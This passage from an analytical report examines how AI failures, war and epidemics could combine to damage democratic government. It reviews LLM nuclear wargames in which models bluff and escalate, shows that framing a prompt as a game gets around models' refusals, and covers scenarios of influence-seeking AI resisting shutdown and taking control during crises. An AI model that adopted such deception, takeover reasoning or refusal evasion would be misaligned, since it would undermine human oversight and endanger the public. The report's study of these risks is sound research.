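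*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a richer game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. There were 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne described them in words without numbering them, so the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only that model was told it was an accident.

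Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The result most relevant to wartime is that some models performed very differently when games had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an army that tests a model in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it will behave in a crisis. However, the samples are small, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing its rivals only six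 times with a deadline and six times without.

These games may not predict real decisions. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, whereas governments often end real crises with a compromise that both sides can call a success. Each model also decides alone, without the generals, allies and legislature that a president has to deal with.

The framing of the question also affects whether a model will answer it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented nations compete for a resource called "oranium". Only one of them has nuclear weapons, so it can win by launching them without risking retaliation. The researchers gave nine models the same nine rounds of history and asked for a move in the tenth, changing only the language of the prompt. They chose a game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused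 to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A simulation can therefore produce a launch from a model that would have refused a direct request. That suggests that the games overstate the danger, although a military planner who wanted an answer could also present the question as a game.

In a study that Payne summarises, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put AI models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Experts in an exercise know that nobody will die, so their restraint is an imperfect guide to what leaders would do. But the models faced the same artificial situation, so that alone can't easily explain the gap between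 the two groups.

All these studies test whether a model would choose to escalate. In the case of the Chinese ship, nobody has reported that the chatbot recommended anything. It made a factual error, and officers reacted as they would have to the same claim from any trusted source. A model that behaved peacefully in every simulation could have made that error. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. The simulations will become more relevant if governments ask models to recommend military action. Until then, tests of how often models misread a cargo manifest, and how often analysts notice, would better measure the danger.

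### From war to epidemic

War spreads disease by crowding people into camps and forcing them to move between districts. It also interrupts the work that ends an outbreak. When health workers find an Ebola patient, they list the patient's close contacts and check on them for three weeks so they can isolate anyone who falls ill. If fighting drives the health workers away or scatters the contacts, infected people can pass on the virus before anybody finds them.

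This has happened repeatedly in the Ebola epidemic that the Democratic Republic of Congo declared in May 2026. The epidemic began in the north-eastern province of Ituri and is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency, though not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 30 July WHO had recorded 3,605 confirmed cases and 1,587 deaths. By 17 November the totals had reached 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). At the end of November WHO confirmed Congolese figures of 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

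WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding its operations. For example, attackers killed 66 civilians in Cantine-Aloya, including three health workers. Looters emptied three health facilities, and responders lost track of more than 1,000 contacts and three confirmed patients, according to KBC's *WHO calls for halt in DRC hostilities to protect Ebola response gains*. A second attack on the town followed on 11 November. WHO counted more than 80 attacks on health care in the first six months of the epidemic.

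Losing track of these contacts could eventually kill more people than the attack did. If 2% of them were infected (an invented figure), about twenty people would have fallen ill unmonitored, and each could have started a new chain of infection. Responders were already missing most chains. Only 15% of new cases came from contacts known to the health authorities, according to data from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention cited in Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 reported deaths occurred outside treatment centres, where patients are more likely to infect their families.

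Fighting is only one explanation for those numbers. Health experts cited in Reuters' *Ebola deaths in Congo exceed 6,000, government data shows* also blame chronic funding shortages and mistrust of health facilities. Such mistrust keeps people away from clinics in peacetime too.

Earlier epidemics show how hard it is to isolate the effect of war. Between 2018 and 2020, Ebola infected about 3,500 people in eastern Congo and killed about 2,300 before responders contained it. That epidemic also took place amid armed conflict, yet it had less than a third as many cases, probably in part because responders then had a vaccine that worked against the species involved. The largest Ebola epidemic, with more than 28,600 cases, struck Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone between 2014 and 2016, when none of them was at war.

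Events within the 2026 epidemic are better evidence because the virus is the same throughout. By mid-November responders had brought most of the early epicentres under control, including Mongbwalu and Butembo, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Both towns are in provinces with active armed groups, so responders can succeed in such areas when they can reach patients. Later that month, heavy fighting near a hospital in Ituri trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than a day, and WHO temporarily moved its Ebola team out of the Mongbwalu area, as Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* reports. If cases in Mongbwalu rise a few weeks after the team left, while cases keep falling in similar places that stayed calm, that will be good evidence that the fighting caused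 the rise.

Even that test can mislead, because fighting also stops people from counting the dead. A Reuters analysis of satellite images found that the official death toll may be far too low in two of the hardest-hit areas. If violence keeps testers out of a district, reported cases there could fall while actual cases rise.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is the classic global example of one shock worsening another. In the last year of the First World War, armies packed recruits into training camps and troopships, and the ships carried the virus from port to port. Governments at war censored bad news, and people called the disease "Spanish flu" largely because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely. In Philadelphia, officials allowed a parade to sell war bonds on 28 September 1918, although influenza had already reached the city, and hospitals filled within days. But influenza also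 killed many people in neutral countries, and the pandemic of 1957 spread around the world without a world war. The First World War almost certainly made the 1918 virus travel faster and made officials slower to admit the danger, but nobody knows how many of the deaths the war caused.

### From AI misuse to epidemic

An AI system could contribute to an epidemic by helping someone create or release a dangerous pathogen. Much of the information involved is already public, so the risk depends mainly on whether AI helps people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

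*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices complete laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

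A randomised trial in a real laboratory is much stronger evidence than a written test, because a model can answer questions about a technique without being able to teach a beginner to carry it out. But this trial could easily have missed a real effect. The two groups were about equal in size, so the percentages correspond to roughly four people who succeeded with AI and five without it. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI raising the success rate by up to six or seven percentage points, which would double it. Participants with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though chance could explain that difference too.

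The participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might already have the manual skills and need help only with planning. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't show that newer models are safe when more skilled people use them.

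Forecasts can cover AI models that nobody has tested in a laboratory. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how AI might change the risk of a large human-caused epidemic. They expected the risk to rise severalfold if models could match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and they thought that safeguards could prevent most of the increase. The survey came out before Hong and colleagues published their trial, so the specialists could not consider its results. They also had no past AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate a rate, so their answers are informed opinion.

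### From epidemic to AI failure

When an epidemic keeps staff at home, managers may hand work to an AI system they have not tested properly, and the people who would normally check its output may also be ill. This is a causal link only if staff shortages lead institutions to automate and the rush causes failures that slower adoption would have avoided.

Covid-19 provides a fairly direct example. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content moderators home and relied more on automated systems to decide what to remove. YouTube warned that it would take down some videos that broke no rules. It then removed far more videos than usual, restored many of them after appeals, and later brought back more human reviewers. The staff shortage led to more automation and more mistakes. The change was hasty, but YouTube already used automated moderation, and it knowingly accepted the errors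 because it thought leaving harmful videos online would be worse.

The British school exams of 2020 fit the claim less well than they first appear to. The government cancelled the exams because pupils could not safely sit them, and the regulator in England then used a statistical algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. It lowered many of them, pupils protested, and the government dropped the algorithm's results within days. The epidemic had led to a rushed automated system that failed in public, but there was no particular shortage of people to mark exams. The algorithm also used ordinary statistics, not the machine learning that people now usually mean by AI.

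Institutions can also respond to a shortage by hiring. During the Congolese Ebola epidemic, responders trained and equipped more than 17,000 community health workers, along with 46,000 other local people, according to allAfrica. Much of their work is visiting families and persuading frightened people to accept help, which software can't do for them. Officials at a tax office or an electoral commission are more tempted to automate, because so much of the work there is already done on computers.

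An epidemic could also cause an AI failure without any new automation. Suppose an agency already uses AI to sort benefit claims, and six people normally review the doubtful ones. If four of them fall ill and claims double, each remaining reviewer has six times as many cases to check. The system makes errors at the same rate, but the reviewers miss more of them. This seems more likely than a sudden purchase of untested software during an epidemic, and it would be easy to overlook because the agency would not have changed anything. An investigator could test for this by comparing error rates in final decisions between offices that lost many reviewers and similar offices that lost few.

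### Which links have the strongest evidence?

War can spread disease and make epidemics worse. There is little doubt that fighting worsened the Congolese epidemic, although researchers still disagree about how many infections to attribute to it. WHO can identify where an attack interrupted its work and how many contacts responders lost track of. In 1918, war spread influenza on a much larger scale.

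The link from AI failure to war has the second-strongest evidence, but that evidence is much weaker. It depends heavily on four unnamed people's account of one near miss. If their account is right, the causal chain is short, because without the chatbot's mistake there would have been no nuclear cargo to intercept.

The link from war to AI failure ranks just below it, even though the evidence comes from the same ship. An AI tool failed during a war, but the tools and habits behind the failure were already spreading before the war. The link would rank higher if an inquiry found that wartime pressure had led officials to skip a check they normally made.

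The link from epidemic to AI failure ranks fourth. The mechanism is believable, and content moderation in 2020 is a real example. But most of the resulting mistakes were reversible, and few did enough harm to count as AI incidents.

The link from AI misuse to an epidemic has the weakest evidence, since the trial found no measurable advantage for novices and the forecasts are opinion. But a government deciding where to spend money also has to consider the size of the harm. A pandemic started with the help of AI could kill millions of people, so it may deserve more preparation than a better-documented risk with milder consequences.

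## What do published scenarios and exercises describe?

Each link in the previous section joins only two shocks. No AI incident has yet combined with a war or a pandemic to disable a democratic government, so researchers studying such a chain have to write a scenario, build a model or ask people to act out the crisis.

### Automated systems that fail together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control of AI. They could lose it gradually, as AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and human intentions matter less. They could also lose it suddenly, which Christiano expects would happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

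The sudden version begins with AI training, which searches through a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Christiano argues that a system seeking influence would also score well, because good performance is a good way to gain influence. Its developers would struggle to tell it apart from a system that pursued only the goal they intended. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would.

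At first, influence-seeking AI systems are useful and look harmless, so companies and governments use them widely. A few fail badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with the money, or a law-enforcement system might resist when officials try to shut it down. People understand the danger in general terms, but a remedy is expensive. If engineers catch the small failures early, there may never be a medium-sized one to serve as a warning and force governments to act. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to behave well, because they could gain more from the chaos after a collapse.

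Then a local shock, such as an outbreak of fighting, puts some automated systems in conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failures worsen the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Frightened people make mistakes too. Leaders keep their titles but lose control of the state. A general might give an order and nothing happens, and the emergency response might fail in the same way because it runs on similar systems. An election could still take place, but the winner would have no means of governing.

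The claim that the collapse would come during a crisis is stronger than it may look, because a crisis can make several safeguards more likely to fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well multiple layers of protection against AI failures work depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and that disaster follows only if all three fail together. If their failures are independent, that happens 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a crisis 5% of the time, and each safeguard fails 60% of the time during a crisis but only about 7% of the time otherwise. Each still fails about 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together about 1.1% of the time, or eleven times as often. About 97% of those joint failures happen during a crisis.

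The weakest step in the scenario is the change in incentives. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a general collapse, so they might restrain one another. They might not need to conspire, though. After 1916, Chinese military commanders turned provinces into private domains without a common plan, because the central government had become too weak to stop them. But each commander could see that weakness for himself, and Christiano doesn't explain how separate AI systems would recognise the right moment to act.

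A cascade could also happen without influence-seeking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that even if researchers learned to make AI systems pursue the right goals, the systems would still sometimes have ordinary malfunctions. If such systems controlled enough of the economy, a malfunction could cause a disaster. This version needs fewer assumptions, and hurried software patches have already caused at least one serious outage. It is also less frightening, because engineers can repair a broken system more easily than one that resists repair. Christiano regards the influence-seeking systems that survive the collapse as the main difference between his scenario and a normal accident or war.

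Christiano's scenario is also conditional. It describes what failure would look like if people didn't solve the problem, but in the discussion below the essay he wrote that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Slow erosion and sudden takeover

Christiano's scenario requires AI systems that understand the world well enough to pursue influence in secret. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that less capable systems could also cause a catastrophe if their harms built up over many years.

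She contrasts this "accumulative" account with the more familiar "decisive" one, in which a single AI far more capable than people suddenly takes over or destroys humanity. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires resources and prevents people from switching it off, because both help it make paperclips. The disaster has one cause, reaches every important system and speeds up as the AI becomes more powerful. In the accumulative account, several kinds of AI each damage a few parts of society. The damage spreads and combines until another event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

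Democratic institutions matter at different times in the two accounts. In the decisive one, parliaments and courts could work normally until the AI overwhelmed them, so their health would matter mainly for whether governments regulated AI in time. In the accumulative one, their decay is part of what makes the final collapse possible. (People could also use AI to seize power for themselves, which is a separate danger.)

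Kasirzadeh illustrates her account with a story set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs, and small countries must choose between them. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and citizens who assume the state is watching them no longer criticise it openly.

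The collapse starts with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts stop essential services, financial markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Previously minor errors in AI systems become serious in these conditions and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. War comes last in this scenario, whereas it may come first in Christiano's.

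The trigger is the least convincing part of the story. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that AI has already weakened, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for healthy democracies. To illustrate the claim, the story would need a shock that a healthy society could easily absorb, such as a two-day blackout in one region, and an explanation of why the weakened society couldn't absorb it.

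Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but not that societies can't recover, since most economies grew again within a couple of years. The objection matters less to anyone concerned with democracy, because a country can lose its free elections for decades without civilisation permanently collapsing.

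Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, so governments should watch for signs that it is approaching a critical threshold. She doesn't say where any threshold lies, and she acknowledges that the idea still needs to be validated with simulations and historical data. Without a specified threshold, the account is hard to refute, because any society that survives can be said not to have reached it yet.

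### A model of the world to 2075

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad tried to estimate how many catastrophes would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction.

They started with five stories: a runaway AI, a world war, a climate cataclysm, leaks of synthetic biological compounds from laboratories, and a long economic boom that ends in collapse. They then chose 19 indicators, including GDP and trade, to represent science and technology, governance, the economy, social dynamics, the environment and health. They extended each indicator's past trend to 2075 and adjusted the growth rate to fit the events in each story. A "high" effect changes the growth rate by 50% and a "medium" effect by 30%. For example, a high negative effect would reduce annual growth from 3% to 1.5%. In most cases, a single catastrophe slows growth without reversing it.

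Undheim and Ahmad modeled overlapping catastrophes by combining the indicators into one index for each area. They then made the indices shrink and allowed very little recovery before 2075. In the "monster" scenario, where the events of all five stories happen, they multiplied the damage by a further factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

One study found that the world would recover within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. It found that several catastrophes close together around the middle of that period might cause a long depression, with no visible recovery by the end of the 25 years.

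Both results follow closely from the assumptions. Undheim and Ahmad based the shape of a single slump on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years, so a slump in 2050 will normally be over by 2075. For overlapping catastrophes they assumed almost no rebound, so the model could hardly have produced a recovery. The 25 years is also the time between the middle of the period and its end. In the boom-and-collapse story, the disaster originally began in 2071, but they moved it to 2050 so that the model could show a possible recovery.

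The assumed rebound matters more than the size of the shock. Suppose an economy shrinks by 5% a year for five years, to about 77% of its original size. If it then grows by 3% a year, it recovers in about nine years. If it grows by only 0.5% a year, it needs about 51 years. In a model that stops after 25 years, only the slower recovery would make the same shock look like a permanent collapse.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues' point about unaffected regions is a reason to assume a weaker rebound, but the model doesn't calculate how much outside help would remain after two, three or four catastrophes. The paper also gives inconsistent answers to its main question. Its abstract describes a path towards extinction with three to five simultaneous catastrophes, if they interact modestly. The discussion reports severe effects only once there are five to seven, if two together do just twice the damage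 of one, while the conclusion puts the number at two or more.

The model depends heavily on recovery, as the world war scenario shows. In 2070, nuclear winter cuts GDP to 80% below its 2025 level, but by 2075 GDP has only just returned to the 2025 level. Taken literally, this requires growth of about 38% a year for five years while governments are collapsing across the industrialised world. The paper also describes growth as negative throughout those years.

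The bigger problem for democracy is that the model measures only how each force affects economic growth, a limit Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge. In the runaway AI scenario, attempts to stop AI systems from taking over key institutions fail, and by 2070 a class of human-AI cyborgs governs the world. GDP rises steeply, so the scenario registers as a boom even though self-government has ended.

The stories cover political events in more detail than the numbers do. In the monster scenario, a laboratory leak in 2037 contaminates drinking water, and nobody ever contains it. Competition for scarce metals makes the great powers more militaristic, and in 2055 China invades Taiwan. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia join the war, which becomes global, and AI weapons and cyberattacks cripple financial centres. The European Union collapses and the United States splits apart. Elites then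 give powerful AI systems access to armies, governments and banks, and humanity loses control of its main resources. By 2071 society has collapsed almost everywhere.

The story doesn't explain why elites would hand over so much. They might have too few officials left to run things themselves, or each might fear its rivals will do it first. These motives call for different precautions. In another of the paper's stories, which combines runaway AI with climate disaster, the few states that escape chaos are those that still do most of their work without computers. Undheim and Ahmad don't develop this point, though it is more useful to an electoral commission than any of their growth rates.

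### What would a scenario cost?

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Monetary costs make scenarios easier to compare, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate one. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one in a large war. The other three involved a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

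For about half of the 12, Stix and colleagues found an existing cost estimate for the same kind of disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They converted each cost into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, $30 billion scores 71, and $1.4 billion scores 62. The lower limit for a serious loss of control was set at $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold that the US government once used to define a national-level event. All 12 scenarios are well above that limit.

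Stix and colleagues plotted the scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm. But they used the same cost estimate for both, so an expensive but brief blackout would score higher for persistence than a cheaper one that nobody could end. They acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent and that cost may not be the best proxy for either.

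They classified each scenario by its final outcome because most had several causes, often in a cascade, which they could not consistently separate. This also removes the overlaps, so a war that led to an engineered pandemic would count as a pandemic. They left out human disempowerment, in which people lose their say over the future, because it was too uncertain to cost, although it is the outcome closest to a loss of democracy.

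The review includes a set of scenarios by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), one of which describes AI causing electricity blackouts that begin in the United States. The location of another is unclear, so Stix and colleagues assumed it was also the United States to keep the costs comparable. That is sensible for comparing economic losses, but the political effects of a blackout depend heavily on where and when it happens. A week without power just before an election could have very different political effects from a week without power just after one, even though the economic cost would be roughly the same.

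*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to estimate the cost of scenarios. The method is modelled on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The government specifies the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination, and insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. This detail made it possible to estimate losses from an attack unlike any that had happened.

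Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write AI scenarios in this way and pass them to insurance underwriters, who would estimate the probability and cost of each. They recommend keeping the two groups independent, which makes sense because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

They start from a standard insurance formula for total losses up to time *t*:

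*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of catastrophes so far, which is random, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. In the basic version, the size of each loss is independent of all the others. Two disasters in the same week therefore cost no more on average than the same two ten years apart, which rules out a compound catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues call this version simplistic and go on to more elaborate ones. To price overlapping catastrophes, underwriters would need another term for the extra harm that two shocks do when they happen together, and they have little data to estimate it.

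### What happened when people acted out a crisis?

In an exercise, organisers give the players a situation, add new problems (called "injects") as the game goes on, and record what the players do. *Dark Winter*, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, combined an epidemic with the threat of a conventional war. The former senator Sam Nunn played the US president, and other former senior officials played members of the National Security Council. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

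The players were told that smallpox had broken out in Oklahoma City while Iraqi forces were moving towards the border with Kuwait. They later learned of more cases in more states, and there was not enough vaccine for everyone. They had to decide who would get it first and how far to restrict movement. Keating objected strongly to federal control and insisted that governors would decide how to isolate their own citizens.

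The political result is more informative than the medical one. Experienced politicians quarrelled over who had the authority to confine people, even though they knew that nobody was really dying. Critics later argued that the organisers had made the virus spread too easily, which would have exaggerated the number of cases, but the quarrel didn't depend on the exact infection rate. However, war remained a threat in the background, and in 2001 the organisers had no reason to include an AI incident.

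In another exercise, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack in a realistic scenario (summarised by Carpenter and colleagues). Access to a language model made little difference to their ability to develop a viable weapon. This fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no measurable advantage, but both studies used models that developers have since replaced. Nobody played the government under attack, so the exercise gives no evidence about how officials or voters would respond.

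### Does anyone model all three shocks together?

None of the scenarios, models or exercises described here covers an AI incident, a pandemic and a conventional war together with their effect on democratic institutions, though the monster scenario comes closest.

| Scenario or exercise | AI incident | Pandemic | War | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated automation failure | Many systems fail together | None specified | One possible trigger | Leaders give orders without effect |
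| Perfect storm MISTER | Cyberattack after years of smaller harms | AI helps laboratories develop pathogens, but no epidemic follows | Spreads as governments fail | States can't organise a joint response |
| Monster | Elites give AI systems control of vital networks | Laboratory leak contaminates water | Invasion of Taiwan becomes a global war | The EU collapses and the US splits apart |
| *Dark Winter* | None | Smallpox epidemic | Iraqi forces threaten Kuwait | Dispute over federal and state powers |

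Even the monster scenario only partly matches this report's subject. Its biological disaster is mainly chemical pollution of the water supply, and its war includes weapons of mass destruction if every event in the five original stories happens. States collapse in it, but the story includes no postponed election, suspended parliament or judge who blocks a decree. A democracy could lose all its checks on the executive long before the country split apart, and that loss would be easier to reverse than the breakup.

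Broader catalogues of risk usually treat the shocks separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six routes from AI to catastrophe, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and geopolitical conflict. The weapons route leads directly from a capable model to the release of a dangerous agent to mass casualties. This helps a developer decide where to put a safeguard, but the route would look different during a war, when police might be short-staffed and hospitals already full. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers AI, severe pandemics and nuclear war, but conventional war isn't one of its main hazards.

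A model of all three shocks could cover one country for a year instead of the whole world until 2075. It could track how many election staff were at work, whether the courts were sitting, how long the government could rule by decree, and who could overrule it. Researchers could add the shocks one at a time and in different orders. If the shocks together did more damage to these institutions than the sum of their separate effects, they would count as a compound catastrophe in the strict sense.

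### What can a scenario show?

Scenarios are useful because the writer has to say how one event leads to the next. The gap between Kasirzadeh's modest trigger and her attack on three continents is obvious in a story, though it would be hard to see in a general argument. Scenarios also help analysts consider events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past ones, because an analyst can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined.

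A scenario can't show how likely its events are, and adding detail makes it less likely, because more things have to be true. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 26% chance. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%.

People often think a scenario becomes more likely when details are added. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Forecasters who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension gave a higher probability than those who read only about a suspension. The combination can't be more likely than a suspension alone, since every case of the combination includes a suspension. The invasion made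 the story easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the suspension.

Scenarios about AI and war carry the same danger because they give a reason for each step. Christiano warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on Christiano's essay, worried that one vivid story could stick in readers' minds and make them forget the other risks. Readers can also misunderstand a scenario. The news site Vox took Christiano's "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, but he meant it to include control of the military. He agreed that the word had probably misled people.

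Even if every scenario in a class of events is improbable, the class as a whole may not be. To use invented numbers, if a war and an AI failure could wreck an election in 200 different ways, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them happens would be 20%. A forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class, while a planner may learn more from a single detailed scenario.

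An election commission that worked through the invented wartime election, in which a faulty update removed 400,000 voters from the register, would learn whether it could restore the register without its usual clerks. It would need the same ability after a cyberattack, a flood or an epidemic among its staff, so the exercise would be useful even though that exact sequence will almost certainly never happen.

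## What do simultaneous shocks do to a government's capacity to act?

Overlapping shocks draw on the same officials, budgets and warehouses. An electoral commission can practise restoring a lost voter register, for example, but the practice won't help much if the people who would do it are unavailable because of a war or an epidemic.

### Where governments run short

A government can hire more staff, but decisions such as closing a border usually need the approval of its one leader. A leader's attention is hard to measure, so the evidence is indirect. Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002 in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. The US government sent relief to roughly one in five, and was less likely to do so during the Olympics, which don't affect how much help people need. When television news gave 2.4 more minutes to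 its top three stories, the chance of relief fell by 3 percentage points.

Eisensee and Strömberg think that other stories push disasters off the news and that officials respond to what gets covered. The effect of competing stories was at least as strong when they left out the busiest third of news periods, when officials were most likely to be distracted themselves. So the study is good evidence that governments neglect one problem while the public watches another, but weaker evidence that leaders are too busy to decide.

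Training an epidemiologist or an intelligence analyst takes years, so a government mostly has to rely on the specialists it had before the crisis. Simultaneous shocks can overload the same staff even when they require different expertise, because the people who write emergency plans, buy supplies and brief ministers work on every kind of crisis.

Governments can borrow to respond to a shock if lenders trust them. The National Audit Office's *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) put the estimated lifetime cost of the British government's Covid-19 measures, as of July 2021, at £370 billion. But a second shock comes when debt is already higher and tax revenue lower, so lenders may demand more interest. Simultaneous disasters can also strain emergency funds. In July 2022 America's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had 59 major disaster declarations for Covid-19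 and 494 open ones for other disasters. Federal auditors quoted in The Minnesota Sun's *Double-Barreled Hurricane Crisis Exposes FEMA’s Chronic Leadership, Staffing Problems* (2024) had questioned whether the agency's relief fund could meet so many demands at once. Congress can refill that fund, but a poor country in debt may have no similar source of money.

A stockpile only helps if somebody can deliver it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) quotes the health department's top official, Sir Christopher Wormald, as saying that the country "never nationally ran out" of protective equipment, although some places ran short. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said it was difficult to reach the stockpiles quickly. A war would make this harder by closing roads and diverting lorries. Two shocks can also use up the same supplies. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022,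 WHO warned that Ukrainian hospitals were running out of oxygen, needed for both Covid patients and the wounded.

Officials need reliable information to decide where to send help. One shock can hide another, as when fighting in Congo keeps health workers from counting Ebola deaths. A hospital that stops reporting may have no patients, no electricity or no staff, and each calls for a different response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that, before the next pandemic, the government set up ways to collect and share data and test them in exercises.

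Help from neighbours works best when a disaster is local. In early March 2020, Italy was short of masks, but France and Germany restricted exports because they feared running out themselves. They relaxed the restrictions within weeks, but those were the worst weeks for hospitals in northern Italy. This is a small-scale example of Homer-Dixon and colleagues' argument about unaffected regions.

### Why overload arrives suddenly

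Suppose an office can settle 10 urgent decisions a day on average, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of cases the office can settle per day and *λ* is the number that arrive. If 6 arrive, a decision takes 1/(10 − 6) = 0.25 days. If 9 arrive, it takes a full day. Half as many cases again take four times as long, though the office still has time for all of them.

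The reason is that staff can't use a quiet morning to settle cases that haven't arrived yet. After a burst, they can clear the backlog only with their spare capacity, which is 4 cases a day in the first example and 1 in the second. Third Bit's *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) points out that going from 80% to 90% of capacity adds more to the queue than going from zero to 80%. If 10 or more cases arrive each day, the average wait grows without limit.

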